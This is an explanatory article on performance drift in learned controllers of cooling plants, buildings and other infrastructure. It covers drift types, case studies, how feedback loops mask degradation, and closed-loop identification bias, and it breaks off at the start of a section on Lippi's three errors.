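# Detecting performance drift in learned controllers of physical infrastructure

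## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean for one to drift?

A learned controller chooses its actions using a model fitted to data. Companies use such controllers in cooling plants, commercial buildings and gas processing, either in place of hand-written rules or on top of them. The model describes how the equipment behaved when the data was collected. Afterwards, heat exchangers foul, sensors lose their calibration and the load on the system changes, so the model's predictions can become less accurate over months even though every machine still runs and no fault alarm sounds. Performance drift is a lasting decline in the quality of a deployed model's predictions or control results, compared with a stated reference period.

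A controller's predictions can worsen without its control results worsening, or the reverse, and researchers often report only one of the two. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, criticizes the literature for rarely connecting prediction accuracy with the energy a facility actually saves.

### A chiller plant and its control loops

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system under control. One example is a chiller plant, which makes cold water for the air conditioning of a large building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement. Chilled water circulates through the building, picks up heat from the air and comes back warmer. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves that heat into a second loop of water, and a cooling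 tower outside releases it by evaporation. Pumps drive both loops. Bigger plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly as spares.

Sensors measure temperatures, flows and power. Actuators, such as valves, fan motors and pump motors, act on the plant. A setpoint is a target value, for instance 44°F (about 7°C) for the water that leaves a chiller. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the standard account of how a feedback loop connects them. Sensors send measurements to a controller, which compares them with the setpoints and sends commands to the actuators. Any disturbance shows up in new measurements, which start the cycle again. If the water leaves the chiller at 46°F, the controller makes the compressor work harder until the reading falls to 44°F.

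Most loops of this kind use PID control (proportional-integral-derivative), which computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. A PID loop holds a setpoint that something else has to choose. In most chiller plants, that is a rule-based program called the sequence of operations, which also decides when to switch machines on and off. Luo and colleagues point out that such rules are hard to write well because the best combination of setpoints depends on weather and load, and the equipment changes with time.

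Learned controllers often enter at this upper, supervisory level, but they can also sit elsewhere. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) sorts their possible roles into tuning an existing PID loop, replacing it, combining with a model-based controller, and generating setpoints and schedules. The physical loop stays the same in all of them, as the paper stresses, so a PID loop will hold a poor setpoint as closely as a good one.

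### Advice, prediction with search, and trained policies

The least intrusive use of a learned model is to advise human operators. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings to data-centre operators, who vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. The system reportedly cut cooling energy by 40 per cent, though *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations took too much effort to implement and asked for the same savings without the manual work.

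The 2018 system that followed combined a predictive model with an optimiser. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The optimiser then picked the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met the safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checked the choice again before acting on it. This method is closely related to model predictive control, which engineers have long used. The version tested in *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) looks one hour ahead and revises its actions every five minutes.

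A trained policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands without doing any search when it acts. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained on the historical records of a commercial data centre in China. (Reinforcement learning fits a controller to records of actions and the scores that followed; "offline" means that the records already exist when training starts.) The policy reads about 80 values and, in a room with 11 air-cooling units, sets a fan speed and a valve opening for each, 22 commands in all. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents, first trained in a simulator, directly control the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa's own early figures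 include a 10 to 15 per cent reduction in amine and steam use, but the detailed evaluation was still under way when it published them.

These designs provide different data for detecting drift. A predictive model produces a forecast that operators can compare with a later measurement. The measured outcome minus the predicted outcome is the residual, and most monitoring methods start from it. A trained policy produces only commands, so it has no forecast to check. Zhan and colleagues trained theirs using a model of the room's thermal behaviour, and an operator could in principle keep such a model running alongside the policy, but the policy can act without it. Staff may ignore an advisory model's advice, so its forecast is worth comparing with the outcome only if the log records what they did.

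### The 2022 cooling controller, step by step

The controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane described in 2022 is now old, but Luo and colleagues documented it in enough detail that readers can follow a single decision from start to finish. It ran the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed commercial building in three-month trials, which showed energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent compared with Trane's own rules.

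Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 measurements, which the team selected from 176, and sets 12 actions. At one site, the actions were the water temperature of each of three chillers (between 40 and 52°F), the temperature of the cooling-tower water, a pump flow, a pressure difference, two settings for cooling without compressors in cold weather, and the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps in use.

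The program first generates up to 100,000 candidate actions, all within fixed limits on what the plant may receive. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are further away. For each candidate, a set of neural networks takes 62 inputs (the 50 measurements and the 12 proposed actions) and produces 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest or lowest values, within the look-ahead window, of measured quantities that are subject to constraints, such as a supply-water temperature that must not rise above 45°F.

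There are ten networks with the same architecture. They start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order, so they disagree somewhat, and the program uses the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Write μ for the average of the ten predictions and σ for their standard deviation. A candidate survives only if, for every constraint with an upper limit u,

μ + ασ ≤ u,

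where the team set α to 1. Suppose the networks predict a peak water temperature of 44.6°F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The sum is 45.2, and the candidate drops out although its average prediction was within the limit of 45.

The controller usually chooses the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding ασ as a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions it explores, counting uncertainty in a candidate's favour and drawing at random with a strong preference for promising candidates. This yields data about settings that the plant rarely uses. The building management system applies its own safety checks before any command reaches the equipment. If no candidates remain, control returns to the sequence of operations.

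The team used a separate hand-written rule for one action, the number of chillers running. Chillers must not switch on and off more than once in two hours, and the model's 15-minute horizon was too short to account for this limit.

The system retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far, which grew by about 300 records each time. This was not enough for the model to learn some relations, because the old rules had hardly varied certain actions. The model could separate the effects of those actions only after the team trained it on data from the learned controller alone.

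According to Luo and colleagues, the constraint step keeps the plant within its limits provided that the prediction model is correct. The penalty for uncertainty helps only partly, because all ten networks are trained on the same records and can give the same outdated prediction after the plant has changed. Daily retraining adds new data, but its share of the training set depends on how much old data is kept. If a year of earlier records is kept at equal weight, a month of new records makes up about 8 per cent of the total. A Google data-centre operator told Gamble and Gao in 2018 that "rules don't get better over time, but AI does", which assumes that the older data still describe the plant.

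### Input shift and concept drift

Let x stand for everything the model takes in, here the measurements and the proposed actions, and y for the outcome it predicts, say energy use. The joint probability of the two splits into factors,

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x),

where P(x) describes how often the plant meets each set of conditions and P(y | x) describes what happens under given conditions. Input shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays as it was. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x).

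The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a standard review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing definitions do the same. Input shift is also called covariate shift or virtual drift, while *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "pure covariate drift" only when P(y | x) is fixed. A table in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists many more competing names. For a plant, it is more useful to limit "concept drift" to changes in P(y | x), because they call for different responses than input shift does.

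A heat wave is an example of input shift. The physics of the chillers has not changed, but the plant now runs at outdoor temperatures that were rare in the training data. A perfect model would still be accurate, but a fitted model is reliable only where it had examples, so its errors may grow. More data from hot days would be a reasonable remedy. Fouling is an example of concept drift. Scale and biofilm build up on the heat-exchanger surfaces, so the chiller draws more power than it did in spring at the same load, weather and setpoints, and the old records become misleading.

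Where the boundary falls depends on what the sensors measure. Call the thickness of the scale c. No sensor reports it, so the model sees only an average over its possible values:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c) P(c | x), summed over c.

The physical law P(y | x, c) has not changed. But as thick scale becomes more common, P(c | x) shifts, and P(y | x) shifts with it. If the operator measured c with a gauge and added the reading to the inputs, the same fouling would count as input shift. Barboza and colleagues analyse such changes with causal diagrams and show that a change in an unobserved variable can alter the relation a model has learned without altering the mechanism that produces the outcome. They also show that one cannot then tell from observational data alone that the mechanism is unchanged.

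Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies, describes AI model drift mainly as a loss of accuracy caused by data that the training set did not represent. It adds that changes to production processes can affect performance. The main description fits the heat wave better than the fouled chiller, whose inputs may still resemble the training data.

### How change arrives, and where it comes from

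Changes also differ in how they unfold over time. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) separates abrupt change, gradual change (a period in which old and new behaviour alternate), incremental change (a continuous slide from one to the other) and recurring change. In a plant, recalibrating a sensor causes an abrupt change, while fouling causes an incremental one, though most engineers would call it gradual. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) notes that incremental drift is very difficult to detect while it is happening, because neighbouring data points hardly differ.

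Seasonal changes recur each year. Some chiller plants, for instance, stop their compressors in cold weather and cool with outdoor air instead. This changes both the available actions and the plant's response to them, until the old behaviour returns in spring. A slow one-way decline is easy to confuse with the falling part of a seasonal cycle, particularly when the plant has a short data record. Luo and colleagues, for example, had less than a year of data from before their controller took over.

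Worn equipment is the most familiar source of drift. Chillers reportedly lose capacity and efficiency over months to years and improve immediately when the heat exchanger is cleaned. A model trained on data from the fouled chiller will predict too much energy use after the cleaning, so its errors grow even though the chiller is working better.

Miscalibrated sensors cause a subtler problem. In one episode from the 2022 work, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The controller had learned this offset from the data and set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F, the permitted maximum, in the pipe. This was efficient as long as the offset lasted. If a technician had then recalibrated the sensors to agree, the same setting would have produced 47°F in the pipe, above the limit, until retraining corrected for the change.

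A change in demand may not visibly break a controller. *DCoPilot* (2026), a study of data-centre control, considers operators who add servers to existing racks. The cooling equipment and the number of controller inputs and outputs stay the same, so the old model keeps running without an error message on a load it was never fitted to.

Operating goals also change, as when a customer agrees to a warmer server room or a facility manager tightens a limit. Strictly speaking, this changes which action is right but not P(x) or P(y | x). The effect depends on the controller's design. In the 2022 controller, the limit u is not part of the networks, so staff can change it without retraining the model, although the search may then move to setpoints for which there is little data. In the policy of Zhan and colleagues, the temperature thresholds and the weight on energy saving are part of the training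 reward, so a new goal would generally require retraining.

### A slow drift in numbers

A small numerical example gives a sense of scale. An operator has a model that stays frozen from day 0 onwards, and each day computes the energy residual, measured minus predicted energy, as a percentage of the prediction. Before day 0 the residuals average zero. Their standard deviation is 5 percentage points, and each day's value is independent of the others. From day 0 the mean rises by 0.02 points a day, so that on day t

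residual = 0.02t + noise,

with the noise as before. The mean reaches 0.6 points after 30 days and 2 points after 100. It takes until day 250 to equal one standard deviation of the daily noise, and after a year it stands at 7.3 points. Over that first year the plant uses on average 3.65 per cent more energy than predicted. These are invented figures, and the independence is generous: in a real building a hot week would tend to push several days' residuals in the same direction.

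Two quantities describe how well an alarm rule works in this situation. The detection delay is the time from the start of the change, here day 0, to the alarm. The false-alarm interval is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed, which statisticians call the in-control average run length.

The simplest rule raises an alarm on any day when the residual exceeds 15 points, which is three standard deviations. If the noise follows a normal distribution, an unchanged plant exceeds that level on about one day in 741, so the false-alarm interval is roughly two years. Under the drift, the average detection delay is about 160 days, by which time the mean error has passed 3 points. Lowering the threshold to 10 points shortens the delay to about a month, but it also shortens the false-alarm interval to 44 days. With false alarms that frequent, an operator has little reason to believe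 an alarm caused by drift.

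## What drift has been observed in real infrastructure?

The best-measured cases of drift come from models that forecast or classify rather than control equipment, such as those that check quality in factories or forecast demand on power grids. Most published trials of learned controllers have lasted days or weeks, which is too short to detect a decline as slow as the 0.02 points a day in the example above, so most evidence on slow decline also comes from these other models.

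### Milling models after a year and a half

*Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (Jourdan, 2024), a doctoral thesis from TU Darmstadt, analysed two runs of the same milling experiment. Researchers cut 392 small pockets into eight steel plates in summer 2020 and another 196 into four plates in winter 2022, using the same machine and plan. The plan included deliberate disturbances so that some pockets would come out wrong. A measuring machine then checked whether one geometric feature of each pocket was within tolerance. The models, which monitored quality but sent no commands to the milling machine, had to predict the result of that check from the milling machine's control signals, such as motor current and torque.

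Jourdan trained eight models on part of the 2020 data. Five learned from both good and defective pockets. The other three were anomaly detectors, which learned only from good pockets and flagged whatever differed from them. The eight models averaged 94.1 per cent accuracy on 2020 pockets held back for testing, but 52.1 per cent on the 2022 pockets. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pockets that are defective with the share of defective pockets that are flagged (1 is perfect), fell from 0.894 to 0.308.

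About 79 per cent of the pockets in the second run were within tolerance, so a rule that passed every pocket would have been more accurate than the best of the eight models, which reached 71.8 per cent. The anomaly detectors scored between 21.5 and 27.1 per cent, close to the 21 per cent or so that rejecting every pocket would have scored, presumably because nearly every pocket cut in 2022 differed from the good ones cut in 2020.

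In the experiment, the second round of measurements revealed the decline. Production figures would not have, because the share of good pockets hardly changed between the runs (78 per cent in the first). Jourdan attributes the decline to wear, ageing, the change of season and other small changes that accumulated between the runs, and expects that an operator might notice only when wrong predictions caused trouble further down the line.

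Two snapshots cannot show how fast the models decayed. A steady decline would mean a loss of about 2.3 percentage points of accuracy a month, but a single service visit could have caused most of the fall in one day. The effects of season and age also can't be told apart, since the first run was in summer and the second in winter. A third run in a later summer would have helped to separate them.

Jourdan also staged changes on a table-top milling machine with a vibration sensor. Seven models first learned to tell worn cutters from healthy ones. The two classes were almost equally common, so guessing would be about 50 per cent accurate. Jourdan then changed one thing at a time and tested the models without retraining them.

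| Change to the machine or process | Average accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|
| None | 98.5% |
| A 0.2 mm strip of copper under part of the workpiece | 95.8% |
| A more powerful spindle motor | 83.4% |
| A cutter with three cutting edges instead of two | 55.1% |
| Feed rates 10% higher | 53.7% |

A 10 per cent increase in feed rate, which a production engineer might make to save time, left the models barely better than guessing. The new spindle motor lowered performance by 15 points, though Jourdan had expected it to have little effect. These changes were abrupt, so they don't show how fast natural drift happens, but they suggest that people on the shop floor would have trouble predicting which changes will make a model perform worse.

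The thesis's third case comes from a company's pigment production line, where a model was used to detect tears in the mesh of a sieving machine. This model, too, only monitored the equipment. The sensor data varied strongly between production batches, and a torn mesh alters the signals permanently, much as drift does. Jourdan therefore had the model retrained automatically at predetermined points instead of trying to detect drift from the data, and reports that this kept the monitoring effective. One drawback is that an operator who always replaces the model on schedule may never learn how fast the old one was decaying.

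### Sudden and slow errors in electricity demand

Grid operators and electricity markets use demand forecasts to decide, among other things, which power stations should be ready the next day. The forecasts do not directly control any equipment.

In spring 2020, lockdowns closed offices, schools and factories within days, and models trained on normal weekdays began to forecast too much demand. Operators could hardly overlook these errors, which began suddenly and had an obvious cause. Retraining on recent data was a natural remedy, although a model fitted to lockdown weeks would be wrong again once people went back to work.

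Rooftop solar panels affect a forecast much more gradually. They sit "behind the meter", on the customer's side, so the grid operator sees their output only as lower demand. Ava Community Energy's *Electric Load Forecasting Across California Regulatory Agencies and ISO* (2026) lists this generation as an input to California's official demand forecast, along with the electrification of buildings and transport and the growth of data centres. Adding installed solar capacity to the model's inputs turns much of the apparent concept drift into input shift, as with the scale in the chiller example.

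This kind of bias is easy to miss. Suppose, for example, that households in a region add 1,000 MW of panels a year, evenly over the months, and that on a clear day these panels produce 600 MW at noon and nothing after dark. A model left unchanged would overestimate demand at noon on clear days by about 50 MW after one month and 600 MW after twelve, while its evening forecasts would stay as accurate as before. Averaged over all hours and all weather, the error after a year would be only 150 to 200 MW. If households also began charging electric cars in the evening, the model would underestimate evening demand, and the two errors could partly cancel in the daily total.

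Large batteries that charge at midday have moved California's peak load to earlier in the day, according to *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026), a presentation by CAISO, which operates most of the state's grid. A model fitted to older data would tend to predict a peak later than the actual one.

Manual corrections can also hide drift in such forecasts, because the corrected figure can stay accurate while the underlying model gets worse. CAISO's *Day Ahead Summer Report* (2026) includes an entry for adjustments to the day-ahead load forecast, and operators make similar corrections, called "load conformance", in the real-time market. An analyst should therefore track the error of the unadjusted forecast, and could also treat growing corrections as a warning. CAISO reports that it now uses load conformance less, but it credits improvements in market processes, so the reduction alone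 is not evidence of a better forecasting model.

The largest recent revisions have been to planning forecasts, which look years ahead. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the five-year forecast of growth in US peak demand rose from 24 GW to 166 GW within three years. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) attributes roughly 55 per cent of the projected growth in demand to data centres, and notes that forecasters have little historical data on many of these facilities.

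These are revisions, not measured errors, because the two forecasts cover different five-year periods and the second can't be checked until 2030. Still, a model fitted to two decades of nearly flat demand probably could not have anticipated the change from its own data. California's forecasters deal with this problem by treating new data centres separately. The California Energy Commission's *Data Center Methodology Memo* (2026) explains that the agency uses connection requests reported by utilities to estimate each project's demand, then adds these estimates to the roughly 1,000 MW of peak demand from data centres already operating in December 2025.

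In the keynote *ESIG Spring Technical Workshop*, CAISO's chief operating officer singled out the San Francisco Bay Area for a significant increase in forecast load, because data centres cluster there (Rothleder, 2026). A forecast error of a few hundred megawatts could be serious for the local network but hardly visible in the statewide total.

### Learned controllers in buildings

In *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings*, Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020) made the comparison closest to this question, between a controller that kept its initial policy and one that continued learning. The fixed controller's performance diminished significantly over time, while the relearning controller adapted to the changing conditions. They tested both in what they call a data-driven testbed for buildings on a university campus, so it is safest to read the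 decline as a simulation result.

Later papers can make such results sound more certain than they are. *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) describes a "relearning framework" from 2020 as successfully tested in a three-storey university building. If this is the same work, the description claims more than the original abstract. The 2025 paper also warns that changing conditions can severely degrade a policy after deployment, but an operator cannot tell from such a warning how much degradation to expect, or how soon.

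*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports that a policy trained entirely in simulation directly controlled the heating of a real house in Madrid in late March and early April, without further training. The simulation had not accurately reproduced the heat gained from sunlight, and the spring sun was strong. The controller still kept the rooms within the comfort range, with few violations.

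The mismatch in Madrid existed on the first day, so it was not drift, although it would look much like drift in a plot of residuals. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found that every field paper on reinforcement learning in their review described a controller trained first in a simulator. For such controllers, the reference period should use data from the real building. If an operator compares the building with the simulator instead, errors present from the start will count as drift.

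*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a study of home heating and cooling, identifies two difficulties with continued learning: keeping online learning sound in a live system, and the mismatch between the controller's actions and their practical implementation. The mismatch can itself make the learning unsound. If a heat pump delays or fails to carry out a command, a controller that learns from its own records will link the outcome to an action that never took place. Predictive control also performed better than reinforcement learning in this study once the researchers had adjusted the energy savings for comfort.

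Most field trials are too short to show how quickly savings fade. Khabbazi and colleagues collected 206 field tests from 104 papers, 183 of them on predictive control and 23 on reinforcement learning. Of the 198 tests with a known duration, which ranged from one day to one year, 82 lasted less than a week and 59 lasted a month or more. The researchers recommend testing for at least seven days and ideally a month, which is sensible for estimating savings but far too short for observing slow drift.

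The numerical example from the previous section shows how much longer an operator would need. Suppose a test lasts n days and the analyst compares the average residual in its second half with the average in its first half. With a drift of 0.02 points a day, the expected difference is

0.02 × n/2 = 0.01n.

Each average covers n/2 independent days with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the standard error of the difference is

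5 × √(2/n + 2/n) = 10/√n.

After 30 days, the expected difference is 0.3 points, with a standard error of 1.8. After 90 days, the length of the 2022 cooling controller's trials, the expected difference is 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.05. The difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 160 days, and the calculation ignores the change of season by then. This drift would noticeably increase the operator's energy use within a year, but a three-month trial would probably miss it.

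Average savings do not reveal a trend either. In the 29 per cent of tests that Khabbazi and colleagues consider reliable, cost savings averaged 16 per cent in homes and 13 per cent in commercial buildings, with longer tests counting for more. A controller whose savings fell steadily from 20 to 12 per cent would have the same average as one that held at 16. The cost of repeated retuning could provide indirect evidence of drift, but only 13 of the 104 papers report the costs of deployment, operation and maintenance or discuss the related challenges.

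### The claim about data-centre cooling

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a 2026 review, states in its discussion of cooling that researchers have observed degradation in the field under changing conditions. It does not say how large the decline was or how long it took. It cites a 2025 paper by X. Wang and colleagues in an ASME engineering journal, *From simulation to reality: A study of reinforcement learning control in operational building environments*, which, judging by its title, concerns operational buildings in general. The claim is therefore not suitable to cite as a measurement of drift in a data centre.

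Some causes of drift, such as fouling, would be the same in offices and data centres. But the heat in a data centre comes mostly from servers, and their load can change whenever the operator installs new hardware or moves computing jobs. The load in an office depends more on weather and people. A rate of decline measured in one setting would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the other. Field data from data centres are also scarce. Of the 28 control studies in the review, 18 used only simulation and five used physical hardware or a production facility.

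### What carries over to learned controllers

The milling experiment shows that a fitted relation between sensor signals and outcomes can fail while the machine keeps working normally. This is relevant to controllers because a cooling model depends on the same kind of relation. The size of the accuracy loss can't be applied to cooling, because classification accuracy doesn't convert into wasted energy and because Jourdan tested models that had been frozen for a year and a half, whereas the 2022 cooling controller retrained every day. A controller frozen for as long might do just as badly, but nobody can infer that from the milling data.

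A more practical lesson from demand forecasting is to examine errors by hour, weather and location before averaging them. Averaging could also hide drift in a cooling controller if, say, a fouled cooling tower affects performance only on hot afternoons. The main difference is that a controller acts on its predictions, changing the plant with every command and then learning from the result, while a demand forecast has little effect on how much electricity people use the next day.

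A controller that chooses the setting with the lowest predicted energy use tends to choose one whose energy use the model underestimates. Suppose ten candidate settings would all use the same amount of energy, and the model's errors for them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The lowest prediction will be about 1.5 per cent too low on average. If drift makes the errors larger, this bias grows in proportion. Error statistics from forecasting alone do not include this bias, so they may understate the losses when an optimiser acts on the same model.

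A controller has fixed limits and fallback rules, which a forecast alone lacks. These may keep a poor model from doing physical damage even while it wastes energy.

### Accidents and the public record

None of the cases above involves an accident, but they are weak evidence that drift is harmless. If all 206 building tests in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues had been free of accidents, the 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate would still be about 1.5 per cent per test, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. That bound would apply only to tests like those in the review, most of which ended within a month, before slow drift had much time to develop.

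There is even less field evidence for other kinds of infrastructure. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) finds that most studies of reinforcement learning for building automation, traffic, railways and river flow were done only in simulation. The longest-running controllers are probably commercial, and their operating records are usually private. According to the 2026 data-centre review, its method cannot capture proprietary work, and companies systematically under-publish industrial results.

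Operators might not trace an accident to drift. An investigator who finds a fouled heat exchanger or a miscalibrated sensor may accept that familiar explanation and stop looking. To show that the model's outdated predictions contributed, the investigator would need a log of them from before the accident, but a trained policy that only issues commands makes no predictions to log. Public evidence therefore cannot show whether the gradual drift of a learned controller has ever caused an accident. Multi-year records of predictions, commands and outcomes from plants in commercial service would be much more informative than further short trials.

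## Why can a control loop look healthy while its model gets worse?

A feedback loop corrects deviations whatever their cause, including a change in the plant. When a cooling valve loses some of its effect, the controller opens it further and the room stays at its setpoint, so only the valve position shows that something has changed. An operator who watches only the temperature may notice nothing until the valve can't open any further.

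### Fouling behind a steady temperature

Suppose a valve feeds chilled water to a cooling coil, and

cooling = gain × valve opening,

with the opening in per cent and the cooling in arbitrary units. While the equipment is clean the gain is 1.0, so a heat load of 60 units needs an opening of 60 per cent. Over some months, fouling cuts the gain to 0.8. An opening of 60 per cent would now deliver only 48 units, and the room would warm up. But the integral term of a PID loop accumulates any remaining error and keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. The valve settles at 60/0.8 = 75 per cent, and the temperature error is zero again. Fouling takes months and the loop responds within minutes, so the room never becomes noticeably warm along the way.

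Then a hot day brings a load of 85 units. In a clean plant, the valve would open to 85 per cent. In the fouled one it would have to open to 85/0.8, or 106 per cent, which is impossible. Fully open, it delivers 80 units, and the other 5 warm the room. The failure seems sudden, but the plant could no longer carry its peak load once the gain fell below 0.85. At that point the valve was about 71 per cent open on an ordinary day, and the temperature was still on target.

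Control engineers describe this effect with sensitivity functions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, uses them to explain the advantage of feedback. Let L be the loop gain, the size of the correction the loop makes for a one-unit deviation. If a disturbance would shift the temperature by 1°C without control, the loop leaves 1/(1 + L) of that shift and cancels L/(1 + L) of it through the valve. With L = 20, about 5 per cent of the evidence of the disturbance appears in the temperature and 95 per cent in the valve position. An integral term makes L grow without limit for very slow changes, so eventually all the evidence is in the valve position. A purely proportional controller leaves a small temperature offset, which could serve as a faint warning. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) makes the general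 point that feedback attenuates the effect of a fault, which makes faults harder to detect.

How useful a residual is therefore depends on what the model predicts. If the plant fouls but the loop still holds the room at its setpoint, a model fitted to the clean plant predicts the room temperature correctly and the residual is zero. If the same model also predicts the valve opening, it might predict 60 per cent when the valve is actually 75 per cent open. In the 2022 cooling controller of Luo and colleagues, local loops hold some predicted quantities, such as the supply-water temperature, close to a setpoint. No loop holds the plant's total power at a setpoint, so errors in the power prediction would probably be a better sign of fouling.

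### The signals that did move

| | Clean (gain 1.0) | Fouled (gain 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature error at a load of 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Valve opening at a load of 60 | 60% | 75% |
| Maximum cooling | 100 units | 80 units |
| Remaining capacity at a load of 60 | 40 units | 20 units |
| Opening needed at a load of 85 | 85% | 106% |

The valve position changes first, but it also changes with the load. If the load falls to 48 units in autumn, the fouled valve returns to 60 per cent, where the clean valve was in summer. Dividing the opening by the load removes this ambiguity, because the ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.25 in any season. A long-run average of the opening would not remove it, and most performance dashboards are affected by the same problem.

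Energy use also tends to rise, because the pumps push more water through the same pipes, though the increase may be small compared with the effect of the weather. Time at limits, the number of hours the valve spends fully open, is a late signal because it stays at zero until the load exceeds 80 units, which may not happen for months. Remaining capacity is the most informative of these signals because it shows how hot a day the plant can handle. In the example, it halves while the valve opening rises by only a quarter. But calculating it requires an up-to-date estimate of the gain, and an outdated model would still give 40 units.

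*Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya, 2026) proposes a similar measure for inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. It defines "generation reserve capacity" as the inverter capacity still available for future events. In the paper's simulation, an inverter lost half its capacity at 100 seconds and a further 25 per cent at 150 seconds. Under a conventional fault-tolerant controller, the voltage stayed acceptable after the first loss and settled at a lower level after the second. When the load rose at 200 seconds, the voltage fell below 90 per cent of its nominal value. The losses here were abrupt, but as in the valve example, capacity fell first and the controlled variable left its acceptable range only when demand rose.

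### Why data from a controlled plant mislead a model

Feedback also affects the data a model learns from. On a sunny afternoon the room warms and the controller opens the cooling valve, so the log shows a hot room with an open valve. On a cool morning it shows a cool room with the valve nearly closed. If no sensor measures the sunshine, a model fitted to this log can wrongly learn that opening the valve heats the room.

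A small calculation shows how badly this can go. Let T be the room's deviation from its setpoint in °C, and u the valve's deviation from its usual opening in percentage points. The true relation is

T = d − 0.1u,

where d is the temperature rise that unmeasured heat would cause on its own. Each extra point of opening therefore cools the room by 0.1°C. A proportional controller opens the valve by 10 points per degree, so u = 10T. Substituting this into the first equation gives T = d/2 and u = 5d, so every record in the log lies on the line

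T = +0.1u.

A regression of temperature on valve opening fits these records perfectly and gets the sign wrong. The slope it finds, 1/10, is the inverse of the controller's own setting and contains no information about what the valve does. A longer log would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, gives the general result: when the noise is large relative to the signal, the estimated plant model approaches the inverse of the controller with a negative sign. (The sign differs here only because the textbook defines the controller's output the other way round.)

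The estimate improves if the valve also moves for reasons unrelated to the room. Add to u a random amount with standard deviation s, and let d have a standard deviation of 1°C. The fitted slope becomes

(10 − 0.1s²) / (100 + s²).

With s = 10, the slope is zero, so the valve appears to have no effect. With s = 30, the slope is −0.08, close to the true −0.1, but valve movements that large would change the room's temperature by about 1.5°C, and the occupants would probably complain.

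*Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty, 2024) calls this correlation between inputs and outputs one of the central problems in fitting models to plants under feedback. The bias it causes is small when the analyst has a good model of the disturbances or when feedback contributes little to the input, according to *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), which studies electricity demand. Deliberate test signals can remove the bias, as *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) shows for linear systems. A less disruptive option is to fit the model to an external reference, such as the setpoint, instead of the measured commands. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) finds that this reduces the bias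 but can eliminate it only in the linear case.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a hotel project. The team first trained a valve controller in a simulator that looked up similar past situations in the building's log. For some room units, the simulator reproduced the correlation between hot rooms and open valves instead of the valve's effect, and for most it showed the valve having no effect. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use also fell as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. The team added physical corrections and later abandoned the simulator.

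Their second version learns directly from recorded transitions. They describe these as always correct about causality, which seems too strong. A log correctly records what followed each command, but the old controller chose its commands in response to the room, so an unmeasured cause can still affect both the command and what followed. The team restricts how far the new policy may move from the deployed one, which limits the damage from a wrong inference. So far, both versions have run only in shadow mode, in which the system logs the controller's commands without executing them.

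### Three errors, according to Lippi

Removing bias from the training data solves only part of the problem, because the model changes the plant's behaviour once it starts controlling it. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) distinguishes three errors in neural networks trained offline and then placed in a control loop.

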